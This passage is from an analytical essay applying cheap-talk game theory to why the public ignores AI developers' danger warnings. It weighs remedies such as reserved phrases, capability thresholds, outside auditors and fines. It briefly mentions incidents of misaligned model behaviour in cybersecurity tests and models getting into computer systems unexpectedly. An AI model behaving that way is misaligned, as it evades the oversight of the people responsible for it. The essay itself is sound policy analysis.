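Lai and Lim tested Farrell's idea in a laboratory. Each sender was one of two equally likely types, and could name a type or say "I won't tell you my type". In one game, both types earned 20 if the receiver knew their type and 30 otherwise, so the refusal was credible. In the other game, both types still earned 20 if the receiver knew their type, but otherwise one type earned 50 and the other earned 10. Only the first type wanted to refuse, so refusing would have revealed the sender's type. As the theory predicts, senders revealed their types more often in the second game.

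In another version, subjects began with two meaningless symbols and had to develop a code. After 20 of the 40 rounds, the experimenters added a third symbol. By then, the first two symbols had acquired distinct meanings in most groups. Among these groups, the new symbol disrupted communication less often in the game where the truthful equilibrium was neologism-proof.

These results support Farrell's test as a prediction of how people will use language. They are less informative about a public that has stopped listening, because the groups were already communicating when they got the new symbol. Lai and Lim studied whether a new message would disrupt existing communication, not whether it would start communication where there was none, which is what a developer in a babbling equilibrium needs.

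### Announcing a plan

Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1991) generalised Farrell's test by letting the sender announce a whole plan for what it would say in each situation. An equilibrium is announcement-proof if no credible announcement would upset it.

The difference matters for the developer that always wants an alarm and whose model may be dangerous in either of two ways, hacking or biological weapons. Babbling passes Farrell's test here because the developer would claim "this model can break into networks" whatever its tests showed, and the honest-sounding alternative, "it can break into networks or it is safe", leaves the chance of danger at about 2%.

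But the developer could announce that it will name the real danger if there is one and otherwise toss a coin. If the public believed this plan, it would take precautions, and the developer would have no reason to depart from the plan. This rules babbling out, though the plan is as fragile as the equilibrium it describes.

Announcement-proofness doesn't guarantee that any equilibrium survives. As Chen and colleagues note, it also excludes every equilibrium of the standard graded game when there is more than one.

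### A developer that would rather reveal there is no danger

Chen and colleagues propose a condition, "no incentive to separate", that at least one equilibrium always meets in games like Crawford and Sobel's. It concerns only the lowest type, which in the graded game is a developer that sees no danger. This developer must like its equilibrium outcome at least as much as the one it would get if the public knew there was no danger.

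With a bias of 0.1, a developer that sees no danger wants precautions of 0.1. Babbling gives it 0.5, while a public that knew the truth would choose 0, which is much closer, so babbling fails. The equilibrium with two words passes, because the developer says "low" and gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is. Babbling passes only when the bias is at least 1/4, and then it is the only equilibrium anyway. Chen and colleagues prove that under a regularity condition, which the standard game meets, only the equilibrium with the most ranges passes.

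Even a developer biased towards alarm would want to admit that there was no danger, because under babbling the public responds to it in the same way as to developers that see grave dangers. That response is far stronger than the developer wants.

The condition is less useful for a yes-or-no warning. At k = 2, the lowest type is the developer with a safe model. The public takes no precautions under babbling and would take none if it knew the model was safe, so babbling satisfies the condition. At k = 6, neither type wants to be mistaken for the other, so it isn't clear which is the lowest. Babbling satisfies the condition if we choose the safe type and fails it if we choose the dangerous type. Chen and colleagues leave games without a clear lowest type to future research.

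### Giving words an order

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) assumes that some words sound stronger than others. Both sides must use monotonic strategies, which means that a developer can't use a weaker word for a greater danger and the public can't respond less to a stronger word.

The order alone doesn't exclude babbling, since the developer could still warn about every model. Gordon and colleagues therefore also repeatedly delete any strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In their simplest example, two players with identical interests have two words for two states. The deletions have no effect if the players may use the words backwards, because a truthful speaker does badly with a listener who reverses them. Once the order rules out reversal, the deletions leave only truthful communication.

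The same procedure applies to the three developers. The table shows the developer's average gain per model if the public takes precautions only after a warning. If the public's response doesn't depend on the message, all three strategies give the same result.

| Developer's cost of precautions (k) | Warns about every model | Warns only of real danger | Never warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.10 | +0.12 | 0 |
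| 6 | −2.90 | +0.04 | 0 |
| 9 | −5.90 | −0.02 | 0 |

At k = 6, truthful warning is never worse than the other two strategies and sometimes better, so we can delete the others. A public that expects truthful warnings should heed them, which rules out babbling. At k = 2, the only strategy left is to warn about every model, so the public should ignore warnings. At k = 9, the developer never warns. However, truthful warning at k = 6 beats silence by only 0.04 per model, which might not be enough to influence a busy company.

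Gordon and colleagues also find that a sender biased upwards ends up using only the strongest words available. Exaggerated language can therefore still be informative, as long as the exaggeration is consistent.

### Learning and drift

Players might also escape babbling by trial and error. Suppose that in the graded game each side makes its best response to what the other did last time. A developer with a bias of 0.1 starts by calling every danger "high". The public responds to "high" with precautions of 0.5 and, because the words are ordered, would take "low" to mean no danger. Developers that see a danger below 0.15 now do better to say "low". As the two sides keep adjusting, the dividing line moves to 0.225, then to about 0.26, and eventually to 0.3, its value in the informative equilibrium. Gordon and colleagues prove that in the standard game, with enough words available, this process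 reaches the most informative equilibrium from any starting point.

The process depends on how the public would interpret a word nobody has been using. If the public responded to both words with 0.5, the developer would have no reason to say "low", and nothing would change.

Learning can even lead to babbling. Gordon (2011), in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk*, considers senders that want more action than the receiver when the state is low and less when it is high. A developer might similarly enjoy publicity about a minor danger and play down one that could shut it down. Suppose it wants precautions of 0.3 when the danger is 0, 0.7 when the danger is 1, and proportionate levels in between. It can then truthfully say whether the danger is above or below 0.5. But if the dividing line shifts to 0.52, the next round of adjustment moves it to 0.525, and each further round makes the error a quarter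 larger, until the developer sends the same message whatever the danger. This fits Gordon's finding that in symmetric games of this kind the stable equilibrium has one range fewer than the maximum. The maximum here is two, so the stable equilibrium has a single range, which is babbling.

Evolutionary arguments, such as those of Blume, Kim and Sobel (1993), don't need an agreed order of words. In a babbling population, a developer loses nothing if it happens to use some phrase slightly more often when there is danger, and the public loses nothing by changing how it would respond to a phrase it never hears. Such changes could accumulate until one phrase worked as a warning. Both sides would gain from keeping it at k = 6, but at k = 2 developers with safe models would adopt it too, and it would stop working.

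Chen and colleagues think such arguments have limited power to select an equilibrium in the graded game, because different types of sender want different outcomes. Drift is also slow. When only one model in 50 is dangerous, AI developers would need to release a great many models before a useful habit could form by accident.

### Comparing whole equilibria

Zeng's own criterion, persuasiveness, avoids the difficulty in "I can't tell you" by requiring the alternative to be an equilibrium. Suppose the receiver is deciding whether to interpret a message as it would in the current equilibrium or in an alternative one. The alternative interpretation is more persuasive if every type that sends the message in the alternative equilibrium prefers that equilibrium. It can also be more persuasive if some of those types initially prefer the current equilibrium but would switch once the others had, because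 the receiver would then think worse of those who hadn't switched.

Babbling is not ruled out in "I can't tell you", or at k = 2 and k = 9, because there is no rival equilibrium. At k = 6, there is a rival equilibrium, truthful warning, in which only a developer with a dangerous model says "this model is dangerous". That developer's payoff is 2 higher than under babbling, so babbling is ruled out. Truthful warning is not ruled out in turn, because no developer strictly prefers babbling. The result matches Farrell's.

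Persuasiveness doesn't always select a single equilibrium. Zeng admits that it can't pick out the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model. It can also rank equilibria in a cycle. In one three-type example, each of three equilibria beats one of the other two, and all three beat a fourth in which every type sends the same message. Zeng suggests that players might reasonably settle on the fourth as the safe choice, since every other interpretation is open to doubt. So an equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing can sometimes be the most sensible prediction.

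### A few honest speakers or trusting listeners

The models so far assume that every sender and receiver is strategic. Chen and colleagues add a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver always believes the message. As both chances shrink to zero, the equilibria in which higher types never send lower messages approach ones in which the lowest type would not gain by revealing its type. In the standard graded game, this again excludes babbling unless it is the only equilibrium.

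For a yes-or-no warning, a few honest developers may not be enough to rule out babbling. Suppose 1% of developers warn only of real dangers, and the rest have k = 6 but are babbling. If the rest warn about fewer than roughly 4% of models, whether or not there is danger, a warning is informative enough that the public should act on it. But if they warn about every model, a warning raises the probability of danger only from 2% to 2.02%, and the public should still ignore it. The rest could even cancel out the honest warnings by warning slightly more often about safe models than about dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues exclude such perverse patterns by assumption, and acknowledge that they need some restriction of this kind.

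(Some unusual speakers make matters worse. *Bayesian Bullshit* shows that when an uninformed sender who always wants more action may be speaking, both the receiver and the informed sender do worse on average.)

A few trusting listeners would have more effect. If even a small part of the audience takes precautions whenever it hears a warning, a developer with k = 6 gains a little by warning of a real danger and loses a little from a false alarm. It will therefore tell the truth, so everyone else should start listening. The security specialists and officials who responded to Claude Mythos could be these trusting listeners. However, they would also give a developer with k = 2 a reason to warn every time.

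A small cost of lying has a similar effect. Kartik studies a sender that makes a slightly costly report alongside its cheap talk, and finds that babbling survives only if it is the only equilibrium. If the public ignored the developer at k = 6, the developer would gain nothing from lying, so it would tell the truth to avoid the cost. The public would then be wrong to ignore it.

At k = 2, a small cost of lying rules out pure babbling but doesn't help the public. If a false warning cost the developer 0.05, there would be an equilibrium in which developers warned about every dangerous model and 80% of safe ones, and the public acted on one warning in 20. The chance of danger after a warning would be exactly 2.5%, so the public would still lose 0.80 per model on average, the same as if it ignored every warning.

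These results hold only if a developer that the public ignores does best by telling the truth. If the developer values the headlines from a false warning more than it dislikes lying, it will warn about every model when ignored, and the public will be right to ignore it. Babbling is then more stable than before, even at k = 6. Farrell's test would still exclude it, because a new phrase that earned the same headlines would be worth using only if it were true. The choice of refinement therefore matters most for developers that are rewarded for raising the alarm, as critics say AI companies are.

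### Why a prediction is not a remedy

Most of these arguments favour truthful warning at k = 6. None of them helps at k = 2 or k = 9, where truthful warning would be possible only if the cost of precautions changed. At k = 6, they give good reason to expect that sensible people meeting for the first time would not babble if they shared a language and knew each other's interests.

A public that has ignored developers for years is in a different position. Farrell and Rabin assume that disbelief can block communication but misunderstanding can't. The public understands the word "dangerous", but it has learned that developers use it whether or not there is danger. Since they have used it so often, it is no longer a neologism, and Farrell's test doesn't cover how the public should interpret it. A developer would need a statement that nobody had overused. The public would also have to be paying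 attention and know that this developer would lose from a false alarm.

Even if both sides accepted that truthful warning is the more sensible equilibrium, neither would have a reason to change as long as it expected the other to keep playing the babbling equilibrium.

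## Can an agreed message, or proof behind it, restore belief?

When k is 6, both the developer and the public would gain by switching from babbling to truthful warning, but only if they switched together. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied how people solve problems of this kind without talking. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Any other place or hour would have worked as well, but these stand out, and people expect others to notice that too. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

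A word can be focal too. Sailors and pilots reserve "Mayday" for emergencies that threaten life, so a coastguard who hears it doesn't wonder whether the speaker is exaggerating. AI developers have no such word, and they have used "dangerous" too freely for it to stand out.

### A phrase kept in reserve

Suppose AI developers and the government publicly agree that developers will use a new phrase, "class-one danger", only when their tests show a real danger, and that the government will take precautions when they use it. At k = 6 this agreement needs no enforcement, because truthful warning is already an equilibrium. The agreement gives each side a reason to expect the other to change at the same time.

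The two sides could instead agree to use "dangerous" literally from now on, but that would take more trust than agreeing on an unfamiliar phrase. Suppose the public thinks a developer may ignore the agreement and choose its words without regard to the facts. If such a developer would call every model dangerous, the public should heed the warning only if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the developer is keeping the agreement. If such a developer would use the unfamiliar phrase about only one model in ten, a 2.5% chance is enough.

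That advantage lasts only while the phrase is rare, and it won't stay rare at k = 2, because once the phrase brings precautions, a developer with k = 2 gains 1 by using it about a safe model. Suppose 90% of developers have k = 2, and the rest have k = 6 and keep the agreement. The table shows what happens as the first group starts using the phrase about every model.

| Share of k = 2 developers using the phrase | Probability of danger when a developer uses it | What the public should do |
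|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Take precautions |
| 1% | 20% | Take precautions |
| 10% | 4.1% | Take precautions |
| 50% | 2.4% | Nothing |
| 100% | 2.2% | Nothing |

The phrase loses most of its meaning once the first few imitators use it, but the public should keep heeding it until about 43% of the k = 2 developers have adopted it. If these developers made up less than 80% of the industry, the phrase would still be barely worth heeding after all of them had adopted it. Replacing it with a new phrase would restart the process, probably at a faster pace, because developers would already know to copy it.

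At k = 9, a developer that wants no precautions will call every model "class zero", so the public will learn nothing from this reassurance.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, says this has already happened with consumer warnings. A firm may be sued for leaving out a warning, but nobody sues over an unnecessary one. Firms therefore warn about everything, and customers click to confirm they have read terms they never looked at.

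### Capability thresholds as a warning scale

The capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that a company defines before it tests a model, is the nearest thing AI developers have to a reserved phrase. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has used numbered AI Safety Levels for its protections and has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to make a new weapon.

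A scale of this kind informs the public only if the developer sometimes reports the lower level. If every new model were "critical", the word would carry as little information as "dangerous" does now. Anthropic has reported the lower level repeatedly. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, and it had reached the same judgment about Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 earlier that year. A developer that gained from any alarm at all would have reported a crossing at least once. This is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't have k = 2, although a company could raise all the alarm it wanted by warning about its models' hacking skills, without reporting a crossing in biology.

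But a scale on which the answer is always "not crossed" has the opposite fault. How far such a report should lower the public's 2% estimate of the probability of danger depends on how likely the developer would have been to report a crossing. The estimate should fall to 0.2% if that likelihood was 90%, but only to 1.8% if it was 10%.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's judgement but raised this problem. The company's system card describes an exercise in which expert teams wrote reports with the model's help. No report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and was not convinced that the method would catch a sudden jump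 in ability in advance. If outsiders don't know which result would count as crossing the threshold, they can't tell whether "not crossed" is a truthful report or what the company would have said whatever the result.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the way the thresholds are defined also favours reporting that a model is below them. No company can ethically test whether its model helps someone build and release a new biological weapon, so it has to rely on partial evidence. To report a crossing, the company has to show that the model comes close to helping with the whole process, but it can report in good faith that there was none by naming just one step where the model falls short.

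In practice, the answer also affects which protections a company applies less than one would expect. According to the essay, Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of weapon for Mythos 5 while reporting that only CB-1 had been met. In 2025 the company had likewise applied its third level of protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model required them. This caution is sensible, but it weakens the scale as a signal because outsiders can't infer the test results from the protections.

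The essay proposes intermediate levels tied to things a company can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model's help or how much a human has to correct. The company would set the triggers before seeing the results. For instance, if Anthropic had said in advance that it would move up a level at ten working days saved, the rise from 8.4 to 15 would have triggered the move.

More levels won't help if the developer is free to choose among them. In the graded game, a developer with a bias of 0.1 can credibly use only two levels, and if given five, it would use some of them interchangeably. A measured trigger avoids this limit as long as outsiders can see the measurement, because the report is then no longer cheap talk.

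By contrast, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview assessment. An overall assessment may well be more accurate, because it can include evidence that fits no threshold. But it is a poor focal message, since readers have to interpret a long argument and may do so differently.

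Verbal grades can still change. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A company that wanted only to reassure would have left the grade alone. But a mayday call works partly because the coastguard knows what to do next. Nobody had agreed what the public or the government should do if Anthropic's grade rose, so the change gave them nothing definite to act on.

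### "A 5% chance of wolf"

A developer could also state a probability and let each listener compare it with their own threshold for acting. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* is about an audience that fails to do this. A boy announces a 5% chance of a wolf three days in a row. When no wolf comes on the first two days, the villagers take this as proof that he was wrong. They stay in bed on the third day and are eaten.

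In the running example, the villagers should come whenever the chance of danger is above 2.5%, so if the boy's 5% was accurate, they should have come every time, even though 19 alarms in 20 would be false. They could reasonably have doubted his estimate, but two quiet days are hardly any evidence against it. If they had at first thought it equally likely that the true chance was 5% or only 1% whenever he said 5%, they should have kept coming until 13 alarms in a row had proved false. An honest speaker therefore keeps an audience for longer by stating a low number, as the experiments with probability forecasts also suggest. However, a speaker who said 5% when the true chance was 1% would keep the audience through the same 13 false alarms.

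One reader of the parable distinguished forecasts from alarms, a distinction that also applies to developers. A boy who says each morning that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that day is making a forecast, while one who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance is at least 5% is more like an over-sensitive car alarm, which people come to ignore. Another reader suggested copying counter-terrorism, where officials agree in advance on alert levels and the response to each.

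Stated probabilities don't help at k = 2, because the developer will name whatever figure brings precautions. They can also fail at k = 6 if the developer is unsure what its tests mean. If the probability of danger is p, precautions are worth 5p − 3 to this developer, so it wants them only when p is above 60%. The public wants them from 2.5% upwards. A developer whose tests pointed to a 17% chance of danger would do better to say 2%, because saying 17% would bring precautions it doesn't want. Truthful warnings at k = 6 therefore depend on tests that leave little doubt.

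### Changing the game

An agreed message changes only what the two sides expect of each other. The remaining remedies change what the developer gains or loses by warning, or what it can say. The table shows where each can make truthful warning possible, assuming the developer's tests are conclusive.

| Remedy | k = 2 | k = 6 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved phrase | No | Yes | No |
| Giving up revenue with each warning | Yes, if the sacrifice is between 1 and 6 | Yes, if it is below 2 | No |
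| Disclosure rule set and enforced from outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside check of each warning | Yes, if it catches enough false alarms | Yes | No |
| Outside check of every model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for false warnings | Yes, if above 1 | Not needed | No |
| Fine for failing to warn | No | Not needed | Yes, if above 1 |

### Giving up revenue along with the warning

At k = 2, precautions are worth 1 to a developer with a safe model and 6 to one with a dangerous model. If giving a warning lowered the developer's payoff by an extra 1.5, whether or not the public responded, only a developer with a dangerous model would gain by giving one, so the public could believe it. Because dangerous models are rare, the loss would average only 0.03 per model. Unlike a reserved phrase, such a warning is one that nobody sends under babbling, so the intuitive criterion applies to it and rules babbling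 out.

The sacrifice has to come on top of the sales that the developer would lose to precautions anyway, which k already includes. A company that withholds a model a week before the government would have banned it gives up only a week's sales. The public may also misjudge the size of the sacrifice, since a company loses little by "delaying" a model that wasn't ready. At k = 9, a further cost only gives the developer more reason to keep quiet.

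*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might convince rival countries that it won't use advanced AI to destroy them, describes two further problems. The first, which it calls the power shift problem, is that a signal fails if a state can gain more by cheating later than it loses by sending the signal now, because an aggressive state can send the signal, wait and then break its word. The second, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions may change, along with its leaders, even if the signal was sincere.

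Both could affect a developer. If it is about to sell shares, its gain from alarm, g, might rise from 3 to 8. Precautions would then be worth 6 to it even if its model were safe, so a sacrifice of 1.5 would no longer prove that the model is dangerous. And a company that earned trust by withholding a product may have a new chief executive by the time it issues its next warning.

Anthropic now gives up fewer sales than it did in April 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale. In November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it was selling the same underlying model as Fable and as Mythos. Anyone could buy Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in those fields could apply for Mythos. The company now loses only the sales that its safeguards prevent, and it has been reducing that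 loss too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology questions the system passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

The update was reasonable because the old safeguards had been catching everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, and a company shouldn't inconvenience its customers just to prove its sincerity. But a developer gives up much less by adding a well-designed safeguard than by withholding a product, so a warning accompanied only by the safeguard is correspondingly weaker evidence of its motives.

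### Committing to a rule in advance

Before testing a model, a developer could bind itself to a rule about what it will disclose. The public would then judge a warning by that rule and wouldn't need to guess the developer's motive.

How much a warning rule helps the public depends partly on who writes it. If the developer with k = 2 could choose the rule, it would commit to warning about almost 80% of its safe models, which would leave the public no better off than babbling does. The developer with k = 9 would commit to silence. Even a sender with no interest in causing alarm may not choose full disclosure. The public agency in *Warning Against Recurring Risks* designs its own warning policy, and it still hides or exaggerates some threats unless its reputation is moderate. While its reputation is low, it plays threats down more as it regains trust.

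An externally imposed rule requiring developers to publish every result would work in all three cases. If the tests were conclusive, the public's expected loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.02 per model.

Such a rule would also make silence informative, which matters most to a public that restricts everything out of fear. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, study a crowd whose members can cause a disaster by panicking, as depositors can ruin a sound bank. They design an alert that goes out promptly whenever disaster is coming. Under their assumptions, each person's only reasonable choice is to wait for the alert and follow it, so nobody panics. They relate the result to stress tests for banks. In the running example, when the unprotected loss was 100, the public needlessly restricted the 980 safe models in every 1,000. A dependable alert would let it leave those models unrestricted.

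Promises of this kind are hard to enforce. A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February, or keep to the letter of a disclosure rule by not running a test that might produce an awkward result. Patell and Guest describe public promises as a way of "tying hands", where the penalty for breaking a promise is a damaged reputation. That penalty is close to zero for a developer the public no longer believes. Voluntary commitments are therefore weakest for the companies that most need them, and a law or contract would have to supply the penalty instead.

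### Evidence that outsiders can check

An independent tester who examines every warning before the public responds doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a developer with k = 2 warns about every model, and the tester confirms every real danger but exposes only some false alarms.

| Share of false alarms that the tester exposes | Probability of danger after a confirmed warning | Public's expected loss per model |
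|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 3.9% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 17% | 0.12 |

Confirmed warnings become worth heeding once the tester exposes slightly more than 20% of false alarms. If the tester exposes 90% of them, the public does as well as it would with a fully trusted developer whose tests gave false alarms in 10% of safe cases. The developer's motives no longer matter much, because the public is relying on the tester.

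This arrangement does nothing at k = 9, because the developer gives no warnings to check. Testers would also have to examine the models that companies don't warn about, which would cost far more.

Some dangers are also easier to check than others. The British government's AI Security Institute could have Mythos Preview carry out simulated attacks on a network and count how often they succeeded. Biological risks can't be tested so directly. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably had not crossed CB-2, but found that the company's judgement rested on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had given feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a nearly final version of the model for other risks, such as acting autonomously, but had disclosed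 no such examination for chemical or biological risks. The reviewers could check the company's reasoning from its system card, but not the evidence behind it.

In September 2026 six of the largest developers (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House that set no dates. In December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each promised to have an outside auditor and an in-house safety team in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

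These pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The reported terms don't require auditors to publish their findings or to test a danger warning before the public has to respond to it. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, not to establish whether a developer's account of its model's abilities is true. An auditor with access to test records could check both the controls and the developer's account, if its contract allowed.

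Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor. Suppose an auditor that can expose 90% of false alarms has a 50% chance of confirming whatever its client says. It then exposes 45% of them on average, and the public's expected loss is 0.56 per model, the same as with a developer whom the public half trusts and still better than 0.80. Even a compromised auditor would therefore help when a developer wants alarm, as long as the auditor reported on warnings at all.

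Speed matters too, because confirmation is useless if it comes after the danger. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, a personal essay, proposes a standing public testing body that would screen each new model within days. An unusually strong danger claim by the developer would trigger a deeper examination lasting weeks. This is a good feature, because a developer with a safe model would know that raising the alarm would bring in the testers. However, the proposal is only a sketch and doesn't settle how the body would get access to models that developers would rather not share.

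### Penalties, and how they can flood the receiver

The most obvious way to stop false warnings is to fine developers for them. At k = 2, a fine above 1 cancels what a developer with a safe model gains from precautions, so the developer does not issue a warning.

But a developer acting on imperfect tests would sometimes pay the fine for an honest mistake. If its tests give false alarms in 10% of safe cases, an alarming result means only a 17% chance of danger, so a developer that warns will pay the fine 83% of the time. It will still warn if the fine is below about 2.2, but above that it will withhold alarming results. A regulator would have to set the fine between 1 and 2.2 without knowing exactly what the developer gains from alarm.

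Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks, even when there is no fine for false alarms. Participants expected that if the risk didn't materialise, others would think them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. A fine would add to that reluctance, especially for warnings of improbable catastrophes, because these nearly always turn out to be false alarms.

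The alternative is to punish silence. A developer with k = 9 prefers a disaster to precautions by a margin of 1, so a fine above 1 for failing to report a known danger would make it warn. The developer at k = 6 that is unsure of its tests wants precautions only when the chance of danger is above 60%, and a fine of 13 would lower that threshold to just under 17%.

Takáts's study of money laundering shows how this can go wrong. Banks must report suspicious transfers to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that later proves to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. In the model, the bank first decides whether to monitor a transfer, which is costly, and then whether to report it, at a small additional cost. If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't monitor. If it is too high, the bank reports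 every transfer to be safe, and the government learns no more than if it had received no reports.

Suppose that in this model 2% of transfers are laundering, the bank's monitoring classifies 90% of transfers correctly, and filing a report costs 1. A transfer classified as clean still has a 0.23% chance of being laundering. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that investigators uncover a case the bank didn't report.

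| Cost of monitoring | Cost of filing | Expected fine needed to make the bank monitor | Expected fine above which it reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62 | 442 |
| 10 | 1 | 562 | 442 |
| 10 | 2 | 568 | 884 |

In the middle row no fine works, because one large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. AI developers are probably in that position, since testing a model thoroughly costs a great deal and writing a warning costs almost nothing. Takáts's remedy, in the bottom row, is for the government to charge a fee for each report, so that the bank files only those that matter. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, because the fee is meant to discourage needless reports, not to raise revenue.

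The danger is greater still if the public already ignores developers. An ignored warning brings no precautions, so the developer loses nothing by giving one, but it risks a fine if it stays silent. Any developer that isn't quite certain its model is safe will therefore warn. In ordinary babbling, developers are indifferent between messages and might gradually become honest. A fine for silence gives them a reason to prefer warning every time, which sustains the babbling equilibrium.

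American figures fit Takáts's account. The agency that collects the reports imposed fines of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency complained that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Much else changed in this period, including investigators' priorities after the attacks of September 2001, so we can't conclude from these few years of national totals that fines caused the fall in prosecutions.

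Takáts also concludes that fines should be lower when the crime does more harm. The government investigates serious crimes harder, so a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to be caught, and adding a heavier fine pushes it into reporting everything. Legislators facing a possible AI catastrophe would naturally set higher fines.

Evidence from Italy suggests that closer oversight need not produce a flood of poor reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections with banks that had none. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase wasn't confined to low-quality reports. An inspector can look at how a bank decides what to report, whereas a fine for a missed case depends only on how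 that case turned out. An auditor with access to an AI developer's tests and its reasons for warning or keeping quiet could likewise look at how the developer decides whether to warn.
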